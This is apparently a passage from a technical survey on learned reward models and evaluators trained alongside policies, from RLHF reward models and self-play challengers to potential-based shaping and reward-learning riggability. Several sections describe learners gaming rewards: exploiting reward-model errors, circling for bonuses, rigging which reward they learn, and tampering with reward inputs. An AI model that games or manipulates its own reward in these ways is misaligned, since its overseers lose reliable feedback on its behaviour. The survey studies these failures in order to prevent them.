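While the learner drives too slowly, the classifier keeps learning to rate faster driving as more expert. By the time the learner reaches 50, w is close to its peak, so the learner speeds past it. Then w turns negative and the learner slows down, but each swing is wider than the last.

Adding a penalty that pulls w towards zero and letting the classifier settle fully before each update of the learner together stop this. With a suitable penalty, w settles at −x, and the learner's speed goes from 40 to 45 to 47.5. Without the penalty, the classifier could not settle, because w would grow without limit for as long as the learner was too slow. Training the modules at different speeds therefore helps only if the faster one has a stable answer to settle on.

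### Reward models that train on the policy's answers

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes reward-model training as a similar contest. The policy searches for answers that the reward model misjudges, and the reward model trains on those answers. The paper's proof that ordinary policy training finds such answers assumes, among other things, that the training already drives the policy towards the reward model's errors.

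In SAVE's training loop, which uses no human labels, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The reward model scores every answer and also predicts the average score V for that prompt. Answers that score well above V become good examples, those well below it become bad ones, and SAVE discards the rest. If V is 2 and the scores are 3.5, 2.1 and 0.8, SAVE discards the middle answer early in training, though the threshold loosens later. The reward model then trains to move the scores of the good and bad examples further from V, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

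The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks. In the last four rows, a 4-billion-parameter policy supplied the answers.

| How the reward model was updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No update | 76.0% |
| More training on old preference data | 76.4% |
| Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers | 76.1% |
| SAVE with the group's mean score in place of V | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
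| SAVE | 77.3% |

The best gain is 1.3 points, while a seemingly small design change lowers the result by more than seven. Pairing the extremes hardly helped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to prompts where both answers are equally good. The reward model still has to rank one above the other, so it learns superficial differences.

A reward model can improve by training on its own verdicts even though c is zero in such a loop, probably because of sharpening, as with majority votes. The loop model leaves out sharpening. This reward model was right about three quarters of the time at the start.

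Co-training can also prepare a reward model for a later run. On a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, a policy trained with the original reward model won 51.7% of comparisons, a policy trained alongside SAVE won 53.3%, and a new policy trained with the finished reward model won 54.2%. Language models judged these comparisons, so human preferences might differ.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model more information about the policy. An ordinary reward model reads only the text of a response. R2M adds a component that also reads the policy's hidden states, the activations of its last layer. The final score depends mostly on the text at first and gradually more on the hidden states. After each policy update, the new component and the scoring layer train on the highest- and lowest-scoring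 responses in each group, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

On a test set of human preferences, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the new component without training it lowered this to 69.2%, and joint training with an 8-billion-parameter policy raised it to 78.6%. On a summarisation task, policies trained with different reward models won these shares of comparisons:

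| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own verdicts | 66.9% |
| R2M, new component untrained | 50.6% |
| R2M | 81.6% |

The second row shows that updating the evaluator can be worse than keeping it fixed. The same update without hidden states helped on the chat tasks, so its effect depends on the task.

R2M's benefit looks smaller in a test by another group. In Huang, Xia and colleagues' own test, it raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on the chat benchmark by 6.1 points. Wang and colleagues measured gains of 0.3 and 1.1 points, though they used different models and a stronger opponent. R2M also lets the policy influence its reward through its hidden states as well as its text. Prasad and colleagues prevented influence through hidden states by having their probes read the activations of an unchanged base model.

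### Rewarding one model for another's uncertainty

In proposer-solver systems, one model writes problems and another solves them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model, the challenger and the solver. The solver answers each of the challenger's mathematics questions ten times, and p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The challenger's reward is

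r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question on which five of ten answers agree earns 1, one with eight agreeing earns 0.4, and one with all ten agreeing earns nothing. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers agreed, and earns a reward for matching the majority answer. The two models take turns, with five updates for the challenger while the solver is frozen and then 15 for the solver while the challenger is frozen. This is a coarse way of giving each module a stationary reward.

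The average score of a 4-billion-parameter solver on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to about 49 after three rounds. When an untrained challenger wrote the questions, the solver reached only 45.0, so the challenger's reward contributed to the gain.

But the same reward makes the labels worse, because it is highest where the solver's answers disagree, and the majority vote is weak evidence in those cases. A hard question that the solver gets right half the time and an ambiguous question with no right answer can both earn a reward of 1. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each round, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. A second check, with Gemini as the judge, found a drop from 71.0% in the first round to 48.8% in the third.

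The solver's performance eventually declined too. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. Bad labels are probably only part of the cause, because the small model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the larger one was still improving at 48.8%. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own data also loses diversity or reinforces its existing biases.

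*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a different objection to the challenger's reward. If an agent should learn to use tools, the solver's uncertainty measures its confusion but not whether a tool would help. For example, a blurred photograph might confuse the solver even if no tool call would be useful.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single model to propose and solve coding tasks. Running the programs gives the correct outputs, so the labels do not get worse as the tasks get harder. This works only for tasks that a computer can execute.

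### One set of weights for two jobs

R-Zero also tests whether the challenger and the solver need separate weights. The table compares separate and shared weights, with Gemini again judging label accuracy.

| Solver updates | Separate: maths score | Separate: correct labels | Shared: maths score | Shared: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
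| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The shared model peaked after the first round and had less accurate labels in every round. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, measured how far shared weights drift. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a 3-billion-parameter model and making up about 1% of it, on 311 short programming problems. In the control run, the adapter learned to write programs, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In the other run, it also learned to repair failing programs and to pick the better of two programs. The table compares the runs after five rounds. Drift is the KL divergence from the original model, and HumanEval is a set of 164 problems that neither run trained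 on.

| Measure | Control | Shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Success on training problems | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Success on HumanEval | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Average length of programs (tokens) | about 180 | 95 |

The shared adapter drifted about 34 times as far, although it had a stronger penalty for drifting. Between its first and sixth rounds, success on the training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, while success on HumanEval fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, below the original model's 79.6%.

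The drift is much clearer than the loss of skill. The 2.6-point gap on HumanEval is only about four problems, and each run used a single random seed. The shared adapter also received more updates, which could account for some of the drift. The experiment provides little evidence about evaluation, because unit tests supplied every reward and repair had 20 times the weight of choosing between programs. It does show that training on a second job can move shared weights a long way from the first, even when the reward is sound.

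### Two models that label for each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote as the reward but takes the vote from a different model. Two models that share no weights each answer the same problem several times, and each earns a reward for matching the other's most common answer. A wrong majority strengthens itself in TTRL, the single-model version, but in Co-RL it can do so only if the other model first learns to give the same wrong answer.

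Yang and colleagues analyse a single question with one right answer, treating all wrong answers as one. Under TTRL, a model converges on the right answer if its starting probability of giving that answer is above ½. With two models that learn at the same rate, both converge on the right answer if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1, and on the wrong one if they add up to less.

| Model A right at the start | Model B right at the start | Trained alone | Trained together |
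|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |

Yang and colleagues emphasise cases like the first row, where a confident model corrects its partner. The second row follows from the same theorem, but there pairing does harm. Model A would have learned the right answer alone, but it learns a wrong one because its partner is more confident. Pairing helps overall if a model that knows the answer tends to be more confident than a partner that is mistaken.

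In the main experiment, four language models trained in pairs from different families, such as Qwen with Llama, and one model in each pair received rephrased questions. Averaged over the four models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was 44.0% before training, 47.9% with TTRL, 48.9% with training on the correct answers and 49.8% with Co-RL. Much of Co-RL's benefit is that training is more stable. With two of the models, TTRL collapsed late in training, and Co-RL ended about 22 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems.

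Across 12 runs, the less the two models agreed, the larger their gains over TTRL tended to be, with a correlation of 0.88. After training, two copies of the same model agreed on 79.8% of majority answers, compared with 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% when the questions were also rephrased. Neither model can correct a mistake that both make, which limits the method.

A 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.8% when a frozen 3-billion-parameter model supplied the votes that rewarded it, and 57.4% when the two trained together. So the weaker model became a more useful evaluator by learning from the model it was rewarding.

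### Verifiers that train alongside the solver

Some laboratories have trained an evaluator and a learner together while keeping a source of correction outside the loop. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs, where the final answer alone cannot show whether the reasoning is sound. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs, giving each a 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors, or 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. A verifier then learned to predict these scores and explain the faults it found.

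Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks for giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults. The researchers trained a meta-verifier, again on experts' scores, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After they added its grade to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the explanations, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

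The verifier then rewarded a proof generator, which had to write a proof and assess it. The proof's score counted for 0.76 of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received 1. A fundamentally wrong proof received 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly identified its faults, and 0 if it rated the proof as perfect.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labels as follows:

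1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several further checks vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or drop out.

A verifier can produce more accurate labels by analysing the same proof several times than by judging it once. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 will find it. In the loop model, this raises c without new human labels, but only for faults that the verifier sometimes catches. If it never detects a certain kind of gap in an argument, more analyses will not help, and proofs with that gap will enter the training data as correct.

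In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. Mathematicians also graded the finished system's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These grades are good evidence that the verifier and the generator had not just come to agree on bad proofs.

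The result also qualifies the case for separate weights, because the generator started each round from the verifier's weights, and from the second round the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. This setup differed from R-Zero's shared model in that training began with expert labels and the two roles trained in separate phases.

Kimi describes a related design for its 2025 language model K2. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report, the model acts as its own critic and grades its work against a rubric. Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, keeps updating the critic as the policy changes. Because those answers can check only some of the critic's work, the design depends on better judgement in mathematics carrying over to reports. A critic could become very accurate at judging mathematics and still overrate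 reports written in a confident style.

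## When does a learned reward preserve the original task?

Checks on a learning evaluator can reduce its errors but not eliminate them. A designer can also limit the damage those errors do. If the system still has a task reward, the designer can add the evaluator's output to it in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, however wrong the evaluator is, or train the evaluator on how well the learner does at the task. The guarantees are much weaker when a learned reward replaces the task reward completely.

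### A bonus that the learner has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards built from a potential Φ, a number attached to each state. The potential might be a learned estimate of how close the state is to success. The learner receives the task reward r plus the discounted change in potential:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that r and r′ have the same optimal policies. Φ can be any function of the state, as long as γ is the learner's discount factor.

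The proof is a matter of adding up the extra terms along a run. Over three steps they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The learner gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses the same amount, at the same discount, when it leaves, so the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the potential is zero where the run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner does not choose its starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount. The policies therefore keep their ranking, and near-optimal ones stay near-optimal.

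In a chain of three states, A, B and C, the learner starts in A, can move between A and B, and earns a task reward of 10 for entering C, which ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going straight to C has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going back to A once before finishing has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If the evaluator sets Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 4 and Φ(C) = 0, the direct route earns 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 on the first step and 10 − 4 = 6 on the second, for a return of 2.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 8. The same calculation for the detour gives 6.29. Both returns are 1 lower than before.

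A good potential can make the task much easier. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. In the chain, this potential is Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10. Each correct step then earns 0, and turning back from B earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, so the learner finds out about the mistake immediately.

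Actor-critic learning already has this structure. If the critic's prediction V serves as the potential, r′ becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal-difference error δ. A wrong critic therefore does not change which policy earns the highest discounted sum of δ, but it can still mislead an actor that responds to one δ at a time.

Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, used a learned evaluator as a potential in this way. They trained a network on data from random behaviour to predict the discounted reward for reaching a goal, then rewarded the learner for moving to states with higher predictions. This bonus, which faded as training went on, helped in the test environment with the most states.

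### When the potential changes during training

The original theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed, and a learning evaluator breaks that assumption. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the proof to potentials that change with time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the learner arrived in s and s′. The terms cancel as before, because the learner later loses the same amount that it received.

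Suppose the evaluator in the chain changes its potentials to Φ(A) = 6 and Φ(B) = 2 after the learner's first step. The detour now goes as follows.

| Step | Task reward | Potential on arrival in the old state | Potential on arrival in the new state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| B to A | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| A to B | 0 | 6 | 2 | −4.2 |
| B to C | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

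The rewards are quite different, but their discounted sum is still 6.29. The direct route still earns 8, because the learner later loses the 4 it received for B. This cancellation holds for any revision, including one that the learner's own data caused.

The time at which each potential is evaluated matters, though. Suppose the potentials are 1 and 4 again, but Φ(B) drops from 4 to 0 during the learner's second visit to B. If the system uses the new value when the learner leaves, it subtracts 0 instead of 4. After discounting, this difference adds 0.9³ × 4 = 2.92 to the detour's return, raising it to 9.21, above that of the direct route. A system with a changing evaluator therefore has to either store the potential it used on arrival or recompute all its stored rewards with a single version of Φ, which restores the fixed case.

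In a maze experiment by Devlin and Kudenko, learners found the shortest route, which took 41 steps, even though their potentials never settled. Some researchers had thought that a learner could settle only after its potential had. One version drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the learner entered a square. Another gave higher potentials, on average, to squares far from the goal. Learners with either kind of potential took longer to find the route than an unshaped learner.

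This result used a table with a separate value for every square. In a large network, the critic's target changes as Φ changes, and errors in tracking it can affect some actions more than others. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, finds little theory on how changing potentials interact with neural networks and stored experience. The theorem guarantees that the original task's best policy remains best, but not that a particular learner will find it.

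### Circling for a bonus

An ordinary bonus has no repayment. Give the learner in the chain a bonus of 3 for every arrival in B. Going straight to C now has a return of 3 + 9 = 12. Moving back and forth between A and B forever has a return of

3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3/0.19 ≈ 15.8

If the bonus is above about 2.1, the best policy is never to finish. With a bonus of 2, circling is worth 10.5 and finishing is worth 11, so the learner would still complete the task. A designer can calculate the limit only by already knowing how long the task takes and how much reward it gives.

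The best-known real case involved a simulated bicycle. As Klassen recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a learner for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. If the reward had been based on a potential, the penalty for each metre in the wrong direction would have cancelled the reward for a metre in the right direction.

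Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends on the states and action of a single step but does not have the potential form, it makes the wrong policy optimal for some environment and task reward. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus of 2 shows, but a designer who knows nothing about the environment can rely only on potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

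### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation leaves a term γᴺΦ(s_N) for the last state of a run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can reverse a decision. In its example, a learner chooses between two final states, one with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the learner picks the state with no task reward.

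Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. This is easy to get wrong with a progress score for robots. If an attempt times out at a progress of 0.8 and the system doesn't deduct the 0.8, the robot keeps a reward for almost finishing.

When several learners share an environment, the guarantee covers the possible stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, but not which one the learners reach. The equilibria stay the same because each learner's best response to the others does. Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which two players could take a safe payoff or coordinate on a higher one. Unshaped learners reached the higher payoff less than 10% of the time, and learners with random, changing potentials reached it more often. The random potentials happened to change exploration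 in a way that helped, and in another game they could make the higher payoff less likely.

The most important limit for learned rewards is that the theorem applies only when there is a task reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma separates methods that add a learned term to the task reward from those that replace it, and notes that the proofs apply directly only to the first group. Without a task reward, a correct potential gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), and so no basis for preferring one policy over another. If a system is trained only on changes in a similarity score, and the final score is not deducted at the end, that final score is all it learns from. Without discounting, its return is the final image's score minus the first image's.

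For one of these reasons, the theorem does not cover most of the evaluators in earlier sections. A frozen reward model for a language model usually replaces the task reward. Curiosity bonuses are often added to the task reward, but they are not differences of potentials.

### Converting curiosity bonuses

Several methods turn an arbitrary bonus into one that preserves the original task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends potential-based shaping to bonuses that depend on the learner's history, such as curiosity bonuses. The agent receives the bonuses as usual, and the method subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. The deduction has to be larger than the bonuses were because it is discounted more heavily. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of 1.2 at the end of a 20-step episode and about 23,000 at the end of a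 1,000-step episode.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the idea, so that the system can take each bonus back after a delay of D steps:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D / γᴰ

A short delay keeps the deductions small but leaves little time for the bonus to influence the learner's behavior. A third method, PIES, multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls to zero during training, after which the learner receives only the task reward.

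These methods had worked in small grid worlds. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested them on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with random network distillation as the bonus. When the whole bonus was subtracted at the end of the episode, the learner never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus after a delay worked best with a delay of one step, but still did significantly worse than the unconverted bonus. PIES started well, then declined as the factor scaling its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and did not recover. The learner seems to need the bonus throughout training in this game, so a method that preserves the best policy can still make that policy harder to find.

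ADOPS adjusts a bonus only if the bonus would change a decision. It keeps separate value estimates for the task and for the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy for the task, ADOPS caps the action's bonus so that the total stays below the current policy's total. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary.

Suppose the current policy has a task value of 5 and a bonus value of 2, for a total of 7. An action has a task value of 4, but it brings an immediate bonus of 3 and leads to later bonuses worth 1.5, for a total of 8.5. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 1.5, which brings the total to just under 7. The learner still gets a bonus for exploring, but the bonus is too small to make it prefer the worse action.

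All versions of ADOPS scored higher than the earlier conversions. The best one, which phased in the correction gradually, also did significantly better than the plain bonus over 20 runs. The gradual start helps because the value estimates are poor early in training. Inaccurate estimates also weaken the guarantee, because the proof uses the true values and a real system has only a critic's estimates. Protection against one evaluator's errors therefore depends on the accuracy of another, although the critic for the task learns from the real task reward. The proof also assumes that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve, and the evidence comes from only one game and one kind of bonus.

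### Training the evaluator on the learner's results

Instead of restricting the form of the reward, a designer can judge it by what the learner achieves with it. Singh, Lewis and Barto posed this as the optimal reward problem in 2009. Let η be the parameters of the learned reward. The aim is to maximise

J(η) = E[total task reward over the lifetime of a learner trained on r_η]

The average is over tasks and freshly initialised learners. A lifetime covers all of a learner's training, so a reward that leads to fast learning scores better than one that leads to the same policy slowly. According to *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the early work tried candidate rewards exhaustively, so it found only simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

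A 2018 method by Zheng and others replaced the search with a meta-gradient. The learner updates its parameters θ using the learned reward,

θ′ = θ + α∇J_η(θ),

so θ′ depends on η. By the chain rule, the effect of η on the task is

dJ_task/dη = (dJ_task/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη)

For example, a learner chooses between left and right, with θ as its preference for right and both choices equally likely at the start. The learned reward for going right is η = 0.4. With α = 1, the update raises θ by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so dθ′/dη is 0.25. If the task gives a reward of 1 for going right, a small increase in θ′ improves the task reward at a rate of about 0.25. The product of these two rates is about +0.06, so the evaluator raises η. If the task reward for going right were −1, the product would be −0.06 and the evaluator would lower η. The task reward affects the learner only through the evaluator's changes to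 η.

The 2018 version was limited to one task and a single episode. In the 2020 version, the evaluator is a network with a memory of the learner's whole lifetime and is trained across many lifetimes. Following the gradient through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues cut it off after a fixed number of updates and used a second network to estimate the remaining task reward.

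They tested it in small grid worlds, training a new learner from scratch each time:

- In a set of rooms with one hidden goal, the reward favoured unvisited places until the learner found the goal, then favoured going back to it. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction error kept drawing the learner away.
- In a room with three objects, one was always bad and the value of the other two varied between lifetimes. The reward led the learner to try both and then stay with the better one.
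- When a learner had to fetch a key before opening a box, the task reward alone never taught it to open one. The learned reward led to nearly optimal behaviour, although the key itself was worth nothing.
- In a world where two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the reward for the current favourite turned negative shortly before the swap. The learner became less committed to its habit and adapted faster.

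The rewards also transferred to learners with reversed movement actions, added diagonal moves or a different algorithm (Q-learning). A reward attached to states can still work when the learner moves between those states differently. A method that transferred a trained policy instead did better on the original set-up but did poorly when the actions were reversed.

This approach has no guarantee like the one for potentials. The evaluator preserves the task only as far as the training tasks represent it. The learned reward for finding the hidden goal relied on there being exactly one, so in a world with two goals it would probably discourage the search for the better one. The experiments were also tiny by current standards, and each evaluator update requires tracking the effects of many learner updates.

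Newer systems often keep the outer loop but drop the gradient. Bahrpeyma describes methods in which a language model writes a reward as program code and revises it based on the training results. Müller and Kudenko (2026) combine learned feedback with the potential form by using a vision-language model's preferences between runs to update Φ. If the implementation follows the rules about timing and final states, bad preferences can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

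### A small average error can hide a large one

When a learned reward replaces the task reward, the cancellation no longer preserves the original task, so preserving it depends on the learned reward's accuracy. Developers usually measure accuracy as the average error over a dataset, but a policy trained on the learned reward can do badly at the task even when that error is tiny. The standard measure of this shortfall is regret, the gap between the best achievable task reward and the task reward the policy earns.

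Suppose a task has three outcomes, and the reward model is exactly right about two of them.

| Outcome | Share of the data | Task reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error over the data is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. But a learner that maximises the learned reward will produce the bad outcome every time, because that outcome has the highest learned reward. Its regret is 1, the largest possible.

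A low enough average error would rule this out. The bad outcome can score as high as the good one only if the errors on the two add up to at least 1. Those errors raise the average least when they all fall on the rarer outcome, whose share of the examples is 0.001, so an average error below 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 guarantees the right choice. If the bad outcome made up one in a million examples, the average would have to be below 0.000001. A language model can write so many different responses that most kinds are far rarer than that in any set of training data.

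This worst case shows that a disaster is possible even when the average error is low, but it does not show that training will usually produce one. A real reward model may generalise well to rare outcomes, because it learns patterns that these share with common ones.

A penalty for moving away from the old policy helps up to a point. If the old policy produces the three outcomes at the rates in the table, we can apply the exponential reweighting that predicted the robot's choice of drawer, with β as the penalty's strength.

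| Policy | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| β = 0.5 | 79.5% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.01% | 97.3% | 0.03 |

With the stronger penalty, the bad outcome becomes ten times as common but remains rare, and the policy improves. With the weaker penalty, the bad outcome dominates. How well the penalty protects against the bad outcome also depends on the size of the error. If the learned reward for that outcome were 10 instead of 2, the average error would still be only 0.01, but the outcome would dominate even at β = 0.5. Capping the learned reward prevents this particular failure.

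The penalty also keeps some outcomes mediocre. At β = 0.5 these are still a fifth of the total, and a perfect reward model would have made little difference to that share. The penalty also doesn't protect against mistakes that the old policy already makes often, such as pulling the wrong drawer.

<!-- Note to the editor: the theorem by Fluri et al. that the brief asks for is not in this section. The paper's text was refused as "not to be used", and the researcher left it to you to decide whether that also rules out the author's summary post (S9), so I did not draw on the post. The last subsection makes the point with a worked example of its own. The theorem can go there if you clear the source. -->

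## Can a learner influence the module that rewards it?

Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a model that predicts how its owner would rate each room, and the model keeps learning from the owner's ratings. If the model overrates rooms with a made bed, the robot may exploit this existing error by making every bed and cleaning nothing else. The robot might also change what the model learns by finishing its best room just before the owner walks in, so that the model receives a rating for that room only and raises its predictions for the whole house. Freezing the model would prevent such influence, but then it could no longer learn from the owner.

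### Learning a reward by asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. A reward-learning process is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R, given the history h of everything the agent has done and observed.

In the main example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function becomes R_B, which is worth 10. If it is "doctor", the reward function becomes R_D, which is worth only 1 because it is harder to satisfy. How much the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would say.

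| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, either one equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each |
| Any of the four combinations, equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor |

A process is unriggable if no policy can shift the expected reward function. From any point in the history onwards, the sum

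Σ_h P(h | π) · E[R | h]

must be the same for every policy π. When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks the career by picking the parent. In the other two cases the expected function is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks.

A process is uninfluenceable if the agent only learns facts that don't depend on its actions. Let μ be the environment, a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent does. The process must then have the form

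P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

so that the reward function depends on μ alone and the history only supplies evidence about μ. This holds if the parents always agree. It fails if all four combinations are possible, because in a world where the parents disagree, no fact about that world settles the career until the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in expectation, and only if the set of possible environments is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, under this condition, an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best policies. The counterpart may need unusual reward functions. For example, if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, it can use 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D when both parents would say "banker" and an equal mix of R_B and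 R_D when they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother finds those two cases equally likely, so the average reward function is R_B.

An unriggable process can still fail badly. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Either way, white and black are each the rewarded side half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

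A riggable process can make an agent give up reward under every candidate reward function. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career follows.

| Parent asked | Value under R_B | Value under R_D | Function the child learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child still asks the mother because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, under an unriggable process, an optimal agent never chooses an option that is worse under every reward function. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

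### Fixing the answer in advance

Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make a process uninfluenceable. The agent maximises the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this with a reward defined by a message in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. Doing so gains it nothing if it must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

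The idea was tested in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the true reward.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
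| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, its reward function is an even mix of the two careers, so becoming a banker gives it half of 10, or 5, while becoming a doctor after asking would give it only 1. The agent could already predict the answer, but under this process only a spoken answer changes its reward function.

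With this remedy, designers must work out much of the process rigorously beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", because Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. That is a serious limitation for a learning evaluator, since designers usually let an evaluator learn when they can't specify the reward in advance.

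### Judging plans by the current reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask how to remove an agent's reason to interfere with its reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, which includes corrupting the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the function's input, such as holding a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera. They draw a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

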